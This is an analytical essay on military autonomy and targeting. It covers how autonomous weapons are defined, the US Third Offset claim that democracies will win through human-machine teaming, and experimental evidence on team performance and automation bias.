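# Military AI Competition and the Predictability of Autonomous Weapons

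## What autonomous weapons, human-machine teaming and predictability mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The idea is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that it would lead to boats and torpedoes that guided themselves. In the 1980s the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects ships. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than a person can. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on defence policy at the Pentagon, recount this history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). In 2017 the Stockholm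 International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. According to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 49 of them could select and attack targets without human intervention.

Armed forces are adding machine learning, in which software learns rules from examples, to weapons and to the programs that recommend targets. Since the mid-2010s, American and allied officials have argued that democracies will gain the most from this because they combine people and machines better than authoritarian states do. Whether the officials are right depends partly on how well such combinations work in war and partly on whether anyone can predict what the machines will do.

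### Autonomy as a degree of discretion

Horowitz and Kahn describe autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. On this view, almost every modern weapon has some autonomy, so people should ask how autonomous a weapon is. Three weapons show how widely the amount and kind of discretion can vary.

In automatic mode, a ship's close-in gun detects an approaching missile and fires at it without anyone on board choosing that missile as a target. The gun's target selection is fully automatic, but only for objects that fly into a small patch of sky, and only while the crew leaves the mode on.

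The Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, instead relies on a person to select the target but can then carry out the attack by itself, including the final strike, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2026) explains. Its software determines only how to reach the target.

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that can wait over an area until it finds something to attack. Some models have a mode that searches for radars by matching the signals they receive with a stored signature. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, and the munition selects the specific radar and when to attack it. The ICRC points out that the user does not know which radar the weapon will attack, when or where the attack will happen, or whether civilians will be nearby.

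Of the three, the radar hunter has the widest discretion, yet it needs no sophisticated software. Most existing autonomous weapons run on simple rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A system can also contain advanced AI without being autonomous as such. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers one that uses machine learning to detect and classify targets but leaves an operator to decide whether to engage. Some writers reserve "automated" for machines that follow fixed rules and "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour is harder to predict. Puscas makes this distinction but concedes that a user often cannot see the difference. The ICRC found no clear technical boundary between the two and treats them as the same.

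The Pentagon draws its line on this scale at the choice of target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator still decides what to attack.

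Whether the Directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a particular model of tank does not. The Bumblebee is semi-autonomous because a person picked the individual target. The radar hunter is autonomous because "radars of this type" is a class rather than a specific group. The ship's gun is also autonomous, but it falls into the subcategory of operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

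Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. The Pentagon classes homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that very probably only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. A crew that fired the same missile into an area where it merely expected to find enemy ships would therefore be using it as an autonomous weapon.

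### Starting an operation, choosing targets, using a weapon

Horowitz and Kahn divide decisions about military force into three stages. Political and military leaders first decide to start an operation. Commanders and their staffs then work out what to attack. Finally, operators use particular weapons against particular targets, and a weapon's autonomy matters only at this stage. Public argument about "AI that decides whom to kill" often confuses these stages. Horowitz and Kahn separate them because the software that has attracted much of the recent attention is used in the second stage.

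A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or plans to people and does not itself fire. US Central Command has used one, the Maven Smart System, in its operations. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (2026) places two Israeli systems, Lavender and Besorah, in the same class. Their algorithms help to identify and prioritise targets, and a person authorises the attack. The weapon that carries out the strike may have a great deal of autonomy or none.

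Rules written for one of these decisions do not cover the others. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a program that proposes targets, however heavily commanders rely on the program's output. Conversely, a rule that an officer must approve every entry on a target list does not limit what a loitering munition does after launch. The technology makes these decisions harder to distinguish. Transformer notes that drones of the kind flying in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a cheap on-board computer, which decides in a split second what is a target, while larger systems in distant data centres handle the rest. A large AI model can therefore contribute to a strike without being inside the weapon.

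### People in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, processes the information and acts. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a person on the loop, the machine attacks unless someone stops it. With people out of the loop, nobody has a role once the system is activated.

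A guard is in the loop when an armed sentry post identifies an intruder and waits for the guard's permission to fire. The crew of the ship's gun is on the loop. Controllers are out of the loop once a radar-hunting munition has flown beyond their reach. The Bumblebee's operator is in the loop when choosing the target but may be out of it for the last stretch of the flight, so the terms fit a single decision at a single moment better than a whole weapon.

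Being on the loop may also give an operator less control than the term suggests. The ICRC argues that effective supervision requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link that stays open. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators, who were on the loop, had time to deactivate the systems.

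American policy does not require any of these positions. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also permits weapons that select targets after activation, so a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and against what to launch, without approving each shot. Officials decide case by case how much judgment is appropriate.

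Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and machines so that each does the part it does better. It is a broader idea than a person's position in the loop. The ICRC describes the reasoning behind this division, which it calls "shared control". People contribute judgment and a grasp of the whole situation, but they tire and their attention is limited. Machines are fast and accurate on narrow tasks, but their sensors can give misleading readings and they handle context poorly. In an ordinary remotely piloted armed drone, for example, the aircraft can manage its own flight while a person on the ground controls the targeting.

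Human-machine teaming does not specify how tasks are divided between people and machines. A force could call it teaming when an officer plans a mission and a swarm of drones carries out the attacks unaided, or when software scans video and an officer approves every strike. Puscas stresses that the quality of the team also depends on the interface through which an operator monitors and overrides the machine, and on training that gives the operator an accurate picture of what the machine can do. Without these, the operator may trust the machine too much or too little.

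### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Dividing work between people and machines assumes that the people have some idea of what the machines will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the demands that military AI should do what people expect and do so for reasons they can follow. The first demand is for predictability, which is how far people can foresee a system's behaviour in a given situation before they use it. The second is for understandability, which is how far a person can explain why the system did what it did. UNIDIR's press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what the two terms meant.

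Reliability, which people often confuse with both, is how often a system performs as intended under stated conditions. An engineer can estimate it by running the system many times and counting the failures.

An anti-personnel landmine, which is the ICRC's example, shows how the three come apart. A good mine is highly reliable: it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. It is also perfectly understandable, since anyone can explain afterwards why it exploded. Yet the soldier who buries it cannot say who will step on it, or when, or whether that person will be a combatant. (The Directive excludes mines from its scope, but they work on the same principle as the radar hunter: something in the surroundings triggers the attack.)

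The ICRC distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from broad predictability, which is knowing what will result from using it in particular circumstances. The mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense but very unpredictable in the broad sense. Every autonomous weapon is to some degree unpredictable in the broad sense, because its user does not choose the exact target, time and place. Machine learning can also make a weapon unpredictable in the narrow sense, when not even its designers can say how the software gets from an image to a label. People may know very well what a weapon will do when it works, but find that it often breaks down.

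These properties depend on where and how a weapon is used. A system that behaves predictably over open sea may not do so above a harbour full of fishing boats, and a failure rate measured on a test range may not hold elsewhere. The Pentagon's Directive takes this into account by requiring tests to give sufficient confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Its definition of failure covers jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as faulty parts and bad code. The Pentagon most wants to avoid unintended engagements, its term for the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. Its stated goal is to keep that risk at an acceptable level, rather than zero, while still allowing the mission to succeed. The glossary adds that a weapon that never engages anything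 would not meet this goal.

### Why states and companies disagree about definitions

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions that governments and international bodies put forward between 2012 and 2020. The definitions differ most in how much a machine must do to count as an autonomous weapon. China's 2018 definition required, among other things, that nobody be able to terminate the weapon once it had started and that it learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Britain's required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France described a weapon with no link at all to the chain of command, and added that no such weapon existed.

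The Pentagon and the ICRC would class the ship's gun as an autonomous weapon. China would not, because the crew can switch it off, nor would Britain, because it cannot understand anything. The Dutch definition also excludes the gun, since it covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch.

A government that sets a high threshold for calling a weapon autonomous can oppose autonomous weapons without giving up much. China has supported a ban on their use while defining them so narrowly that the ban would not cover weapons with less autonomy. Britain gave an assurance that it had no plans to acquire such weapons, which Article 36, a campaign group, said "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint". Taddeo and Blanchard accept that rules about future machines can get ahead of the technology, but they think that in this case such definitions draw attention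 away from weapons that armies already have. The problem with a low threshold is that it also covers defensive guns that have protected ships for decades. Norway tried to avoid this by excluding highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time.

Definitions also differ on predictability. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The Pentagon leaves unpredictability out of its definition and treats it as a problem for designers and testers. After a decade of work, negotiators in Geneva have agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons but not yet on how to define them.

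The confusion surfaced in a commercial dispute in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). Anthropic objected in particular to "fully autonomous weapons", meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The Directive's glossary has no such category. The Pentagon's broader term, "autonomous weapon systems", includes the ship's gun supervised by its crew, which Anthropic's term excludes. The radar-hunting munition is plainly autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, but whether it is fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense depends on whether the person who launches it counts as part of the loop.

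The two sides also had different software in mind. Anthropic objected that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are not reliable enough for the job. Horowitz and Kahn think the two sides' different use of terms contributed to the rupture. They reply that software running on a weapon needs to be narrow and well bounded, and that it is not yet clear what a large language model would add. Their reply addresses the concern about running these models on weapons, but not the use of the same models earlier, to choose targets.

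In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions but keeping their structure. Horowitz and Kahn want lawmakers to stop treating autonomy as a yes-or-no property. A scale of autonomy describes the weapons better, but officials still need a cut-off to decide whether a particular drone requires senior approval before troops receive it.

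## The claim that democracies will win through human-machine teaming

The idea that democracies combine people and machines better than their rivals entered American policy with the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon launched the strategy in 2014 to seek a lasting military lead through autonomy and human-machine teaming. Its chief advocate, then deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, compared democracies with authoritarian states in only a few sentences of a long speech. He called his view a hypothesis, but later writers gave it more weight.

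### The Third Offset Strategy

An offset strategy deters a large rival without matching its numbers of tanks or ships. The United States looks for a technology, and a way of organising forces around it, that cancels out the rival's strengths. Work described two earlier offsets in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech he gave that December at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In the 1950s American forces relied on small nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet army's numbers in Europe. The threat to use them was no longer believable once the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to do the same job.

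By 2015 China and Russia had nearly caught up in guided weapons. In Eliason (2017), *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, Work listed three problems for the new strategy to solve. Rivals would be fighting close to home, while most American forces were in the United States. The rivals could link sensors, command posts and long-range missiles into networks almost as good as the American ones. They had also spent heavily on cyber, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could break up the American networks. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended putting AI and autonomous systems into those networks. Its members believed AI had reached an inflection point, though Work admitted they could not prove it.

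He summed up the strategy, as Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported, as a bet that AI and autonomy would open a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". His December speech named five technologies:

- **Learning machines** would handle jobs that are too fast for people, such as missile defence, cyber defence and working out how to counter an unfamiliar radar signal in mid-mission. They would also search large amounts of data for early signs of an attack.
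- **Human-machine collaboration** meant computers helping people to decide. Work's example was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which shows the pilot a digest of what the aircraft's sensors pick up.
- **Assisted human operations** meant equipping soldiers with wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons.
- **Human-machine combat teaming** meant crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together, as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already could.
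- **Network-enabled weapons** would keep working under jamming and cyber attack. The Pentagon was already modifying a small bomb to work without satellite navigation.

A shared network would connect the five. Work imagined seven missiles flying at a group of ships. One flies high, monitors the ships' defenses and reports anything new. A learning machine suggests a response, a commander adjusts the plan, and the next seven missiles launch with altered software. Work acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted whether anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

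The plan never required a person to make every decision. Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but that if the United States were attacked at machine speed, it would want a machine to protect it. He pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, an air-defence system whose software works out which incoming rockets will hit open ground and lets them fall. He described the network-enabled weapons as "semi-autonomous" and shortly afterwards listed them as "autonomous", although the Pentagon's directive treats these as separate classes. The American force he had in mind was therefore partly automated, and differed from a fully automated one only in degree.

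### Why authoritarian states would automate

Work drew the comparison with authoritarian states near the end of the December speech. He suggested that regimes that see people as the weak link and do not trust them "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he cited the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, a planned network of sensors and long-range weapons, which he said the Soviets had meant to automate completely. Earlier in the speech he had quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, who thought that a fully robotic unit able to operate by itself might soon be possible.

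This evidence is weak. Work gave no source for the Soviet design, and the planners may have wanted full automation because they distrusted their officers, but they may equally have wanted speed, which was Work's own reason for automating missile defence. In the words Work quoted, Gerasimov was forecasting a technology and did not say whether Russian commanders could trust their soldiers.

Work offered a different motive at a Washington Post event. According to the Daily Herald, he said that authoritarian governments might like weapons that act independently because a handful of leaders could then keep the power to act to themselves. This motive is more plausible, since a ruler who fears a mutiny has reason to want weapons that cannot refuse an order. But the same ruler might also hesitate to field weapons that his own staff cannot supervise.

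Work also expected young Americans who had grown up with computers in a democracy to beat people who had grown up with them under an authoritarian government. A month earlier, in a conversation that the Pentagon published as *Reagan Defense Forum*, he had said the advantage lay with junior officers, who knew the new technology and could invent new ways of fighting with the help of seniors who knew how to run a campaign. He added that an authoritarian rival that had to adopt American methods would end up changing its armed forces and eventually its society, which would make war less likely.

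By Work's reasoning, rivals would fight worse if they automated fully and become less authoritarian if they copied American teaming. The argument is hard to test because either outcome would count as a success. Breaking Defense raised a historical counterexample in its report on the December speech. In the First World War, small teams of German soldiers acted on their own initiative to slip through gaps in the French and British lines. Nazi Germany later added tanks, radios and aircraft to these tactics and defeated the rigidly commanded armies of democracies. The Nazi state gave its junior officers wide freedom in battle but continued to crush dissent at home.

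Work was also more cautious than some of his audience about how long the advantage would last. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015), a press account of the Reagan forum, described people as the one American advantage that China could not copy or steal. In December, Freedberg asked Work whether the United States had anything its rivals could not duplicate. Work saw "a marked advantage as we start" in people but declined to promise that it would last, and he thought it would be a problem if rivals became better at letting junior leaders experiment and fail. He expected others to follow quickly on the technology, because commercial firms were developing it and anyone could buy it.

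### How the claim developed after Work

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US body of which Work was vice-chair, published its final report in 2021. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* ties the use of AI to "mission command", the principle that a commander states the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it. It calls this approach human-centric and says it should remain the standard for the foreseeable future. But its list of what will decide the advantage in war names data, algorithms, networks, weapons and operating concepts, and leaves out trust in junior personnel. It also warns, in a passage that HSToday quoted, that human operators without AI could not keep up with drone swarms or missile attacks.

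NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* compares the United States with its rivals more directly on safety, and reports "little evidence" that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures for designing and using autonomous weapons. This is only weak support for the view that they lack such procedures, because states seldom publish how they test weapons. Work's suspicion about leaders who trust machines more than people reappears in a footnote as one reason why a country might let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

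*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) makes a fuller version of the claim. It came out in January 2024 from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit organisation. The paper assumes that China may match the West in technology and surpass it in the capacity to replace losses, so any advantage must come from how well forces use their machines. It argues that a rival with the same equipment would still find it difficult to perform as well as Britain and the United States, because they trust their militaries to adapt and innovate at the lowest level, have long experience of combining different kinds of forces, and do not suffer from "authoritarian pathologies", meaning endemic corruption, promotion for loyalty and heavy censorship.

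These pathologies make the argument easier to follow than Work's appeal to people who grew up in a democracy. Officers who owe their posts to loyalty have a reason to hide the faults of a system their superiors favour, and a corrupt supplier can fake a test result. But Kaushal and colleagues support the argument with informed opinion. They drew on three expert workshops held between November 2022 and February 2023, existing literature and consultations, and did not compare democratic and authoritarian units using similar tools. One of their examples comes from Ukraine, where each side has made small changes to the satellite coordinates in the other's systems, and success has depended on noticing the errors early. The example is a good reason to keep alert people in the system, but it is weaker evidence for an advantage of democracy, since Russia uses the same tactic.

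Kaushal and colleagues are also unsure whether centralised command will work better than giving junior commanders more freedom. In their account, China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to relieve senior commanders of information overload so that they can control small units directly. People would still be in charge, unlike in the full automation that Work predicted. Kaushal and colleagues note that trading algorithms gave individuals in financial markets more control but made the market as a whole more complex and uncertain. An army that gives well-equipped junior commanders more freedom might have the same trouble.

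They also don't think Western institutions are ready, and they want political leaders to impose a clear vision from the top. Defence bureaucracies discourage experiments because they try to avoid waste. A corporal's freedom to improvise with a drone helps little if the drone takes ten years to arrive.

### The four premises

Set out step by step, the argument needs four premises:

1. Teams of people and machines beat people or machines alone.
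2. Democratic forces make better teams because they trust junior personnel.
3. Authoritarian states will prefer full automation.
4. Full automation will not beat good teams.

The importance of each premise depends on what rival states do. If authoritarian states automate fully, democratic teams need only be good, and the outcome depends on whether automation can beat a good human-machine team. If authoritarian states build teams of their own, democratic teams have to be better than theirs. The claim could therefore hold even if the forecast about authoritarian automation is wrong, but only if trust in junior personnel makes as much difference as the claim's advocates think.

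Kaushal and colleagues base the premise that human-machine teams outperform people or machines alone on the usual division of strengths between human judgment and machine speed. That division makes a combined advantage likely but doesn't prove it. Defense News reported that Work relied on chess when he made the case in London in September 2015. The strongest evidence against the premise would be experiments in which a team does worse than its better member would have done alone. Beating the average of the two is not enough, because a commander could give the job to whichever is better. The experiments would also need to resemble combat, with little time, broken communications and an opponent feeding the machine false data.

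The premise that democratic forces will form better human-machine teams assumes that democracies delegate more to junior personnel and that delegation produces better teams. Authoritarian forces that delegate widely, as the German army did, would count against the first claim. So would democratic commanders who used better communications to take decisions away from their juniors. The second claim would fail if centralised and decentralised units performed equally well with the same software. The failure would be more serious if AI removed the information bottlenecks that have long slowed central control, because delegation is partly a way to deal with them.

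**Authoritarian states and full automation.** Doctrine, training and purchases would be better evidence of whether authoritarian states favor full automation than the speeches of generals. If such a state spent heavily on tools to help its officers decide, or required human approval for attacks, the forecast that it will favor full automation would look wrong. The forecast would also matter much less if democracies automated just as fast. Even a democracy that trusts its soldiers completely may prefer to send machines, because doing so could save its soldiers' lives, which is a strong motive. Kaushal and colleagues want to move risk from people to expendable machines, partly because opponents may believe that Western states will give up a distant war once casualties mount.

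A human-machine team may make better decisions than a fully automated force and still lose, because the machines act sooner or because the opponent can afford twenty of them. Realistic exercises or battles in which automated forces beat well-trained teams would count against the premise, above all if they won where radio links had failed. Work had already conceded part of this point. According to the Daily Herald, he said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen too fast for humans to react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. The more of a war that happens at this speed, the less the humans on the team have to do. Kaushal and colleagues, however, mention experiments in which automated swarms tended to fight each other to a stalemate. They suggest that direct fighting between the people on each side might then decide the outcome.

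### The claim that AI favours autocracies

The opposing view is that AI suits authoritarian government. The philanthropist George Soros has warned that the technology is particularly good at producing tools of control, which help repressive regimes and endanger open societies. In one version of the argument, a state that collects its citizens' data without restriction has more data for training AI, and the AI then helps it watch and control those citizens, which yields still more data.

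A military version of the argument starts with why soldiers fight. Democracies have often been good at mobilising many citizens and giving them a cause. Machines don't have to be motivated, and they do not disobey when a war lacks public support. If machines do more of the fighting, democracies lose some of the benefit of motivated citizens, and a dictator has less to fear from unwilling troops. This directly challenges Work's assumption that the quality of a country's people will keep mattering.

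Authoritarian governments may also accept methods that democracies reject. Work said that rivals were trying to enhance soldiers themselves, as distinct from their equipment, and that this scared him. The United States had yet to decide whether it was comfortable doing the same. Breaking Defense took him to mean that more flexible ethics might let Russia and China exploit technologies that Americans would not.

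The argument from data is the weakest of these. Records of citizens' faces, purchases and movements may help a police force, but they do not help train a missile to recognize a camouflaged launcher. Censorship also narrows what people write and record, so a larger collection may be less varied. The argument from obedience is harder to answer, but it depends on machines replacing soldiers on a large scale. A force that needs people to maintain, supply and direct its machines still needs their cooperation. Looser restraints may bring a weapon into service sooner, but they do not ensure that it works.

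### A "democratic offset"

The "democratic offset" is a proposal for how democracies could compensate if autocracies gain a battlefield advantage from AI. Like Work's argument, it rests on the belief that free societies have something their rivals lack. Work emphasised initiative, while the proposal emphasises contestation, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision, and participation by citizens outside the military.

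People and software would each be able to challenge the other. Software could warn an officer that an order appears unlawful, for instance because it fails to distinguish civilians from combatants, and in some cases could refuse to carry it out. People would need the right and the knowledge to overrule the software. The example to follow is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a satellite warning of an American missile strike. Developers would also have to supply at least one alternative way of modelling the same data, so that commanders did not mistake a single model's output for fact.

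On this view, democracy matters because people learn to object by practising. A soldier who has argued with officials and employers in civilian life, and whose country tolerates dissent, is more likely to question a bad order or a bad recommendation. A rule requiring human control therefore means less in a state that punishes disobedience severely, because the person in the loop has little choice. Petrov is an awkward example for the theory, since he served an authoritarian state. His case shows that one person's judgment can matter a great deal, but not that people like him are more common in democracies.

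Civilians would also take part, as they have in Ukraine by analysing public images and data, helping to locate Russian troops, flying drones and raising money for equipment. Supporters of the proposal would prepare for this by teaching digital skills widely. They would also divide control of a city's electricity, traffic and payment systems among many groups, so that an invader could not take over by seizing a few central points. Ukraine's experience makes the idea credible for a country defending its own territory, but the idea is less useful to American forces crossing the Pacific, which was the problem the Third Offset was meant to solve.

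The proposal also has drawbacks. Armies depend on discipline and secrecy, which limit how openly anyone can argue about a targeting system. When civilians help find targets, it becomes harder to distinguish them from combatants, as the laws of war require. Challenging a decision also takes time. A staff officer reviewing tomorrow's target list can check it against a second model's output, but a ship's crew has no time to do this when a missile is seconds away.

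## How well human-machine teams perform

Two of the four premises are only about performance. One is that teams of people and machines outperform either working alone, and the other is that full automation will not outperform good teams. Neither depends on what kind of government a team serves, so both civilian and military experiments are relevant to them.

### What a person has to add

Advocates of human-machine teams expect people to supply context, catch the machine's errors and judge whether an action serves the purpose of the operation. An air-defence officer may know that friendly aircraft are due to return along a certain route when the radar software has no record of it. An analyst may notice that the software has labelled a fuel truck in an image as a launcher. A commander may spare a legitimate target because hitting it would wreck a ceasefire.

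To correct a machine's mistakes, people need more than time to intervene. They also need information that did not come from the machine, because an officer who sees only the symbol the software has drawn cannot check whether the software is right. And they need to know when the machine tends to be wrong, or they will overrule it in the wrong cases.

The more accurate a machine is, the less often a human reviewer can wrongly overrule it and still reduce errors. Suppose a machine chooses between two options and errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors but also overrules a share *f* of the correct choices. The team's error rate is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which is lower than the machine's own only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the machine errs 20% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors helps as long as they overrule fewer than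 one in eight correct choices. If it errs 2% of the time, the same reviewer must overrule fewer than about one in a hundred.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a commander would not, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through have different consequences. A reviewer who slightly raises the total error rate may still be worth having if they prevent the most serious errors.

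### Freestyle chess

Robert Work used chess to argue for human-machine teaming in 2015. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which players could consult a computer. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that admitted any mix of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using chess programs on three ordinary computers. They were good at comparing the programs' suggestions and choosing which lines to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and could even beat strong players with a machine and a worse process.

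Chess engines in 2005 still misjudged some long-term features of a position, so a person could catch some of their errors. Engines have since become far stronger than any human player, and a grandmaster who overrules one today is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and may consult engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A skilled operator may still gain something by choosing an opening or telling the engine where to search longer, but has little to gain by rejecting its moves.

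Chess suits machines unusually well because both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and an engine can practise by playing itself millions of times. War has none of these features, so people may stay useful for longer there. But the amateurs won partly because the engines had weaknesses that programmers later removed, and people in military teams could also become less useful as their machines improve.

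### What experiments on teams have found

Most of the systematic evidence comes from civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the meta-analysis could compare each team with its better member as well as with the people in it.

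The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means the team did worse.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
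| Team against its better member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped the people who used it, but on average the human-AI teams did worse than the stronger party would have done alone. The premise that teams beat either party alone is therefore false in general. It holds under particular conditions, which the lower rows of the table suggest.

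In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does when deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or whether to fire. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Drafting a plan of attack is closer to a creation task, so a planning staff may gain more from AI than the crew of an air-defence battery. However, the evidence for a gain in creation tasks is thin, because it rests on 34 of the 370 effect sizes and the confidence interval includes zero.

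The relative strength of the person and the AI made the largest difference to team performance. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments. If so, teams will lose their advantage on any task where AI overtakes people, much as they did in chess.

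These results apply mainly to one form of teaming. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an officer does when approving or rejecting a recommended target. Only three of the experiments tested another form, in which the task is divided between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but it was estimated from only four effect sizes, so the true value could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain.

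The average is also a weak predictor of how any particular team will perform, because nearly 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. They also identified the better member of the team after seeing the scores, while a commander has to know beforehand whether the officer or the software will do better.

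### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Psychologists call the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's good advice, algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. The ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By that account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

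Two of the same researchers had earlier tested how readily people defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After they answered, most received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

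People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no knowledge of AI are wary of it, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot rely on it more appropriately. But switching was not necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

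The 2026 study comes closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians, according to a statistical model. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an AI that had "undergone extensive testing and training" as for one still in development, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

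Kahn and colleagues report that both groups were equally prone to reject correct advice, with cadets doing so in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, they received advice in about 519 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer, and to count cadets who kept a correct answer as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own judgment.

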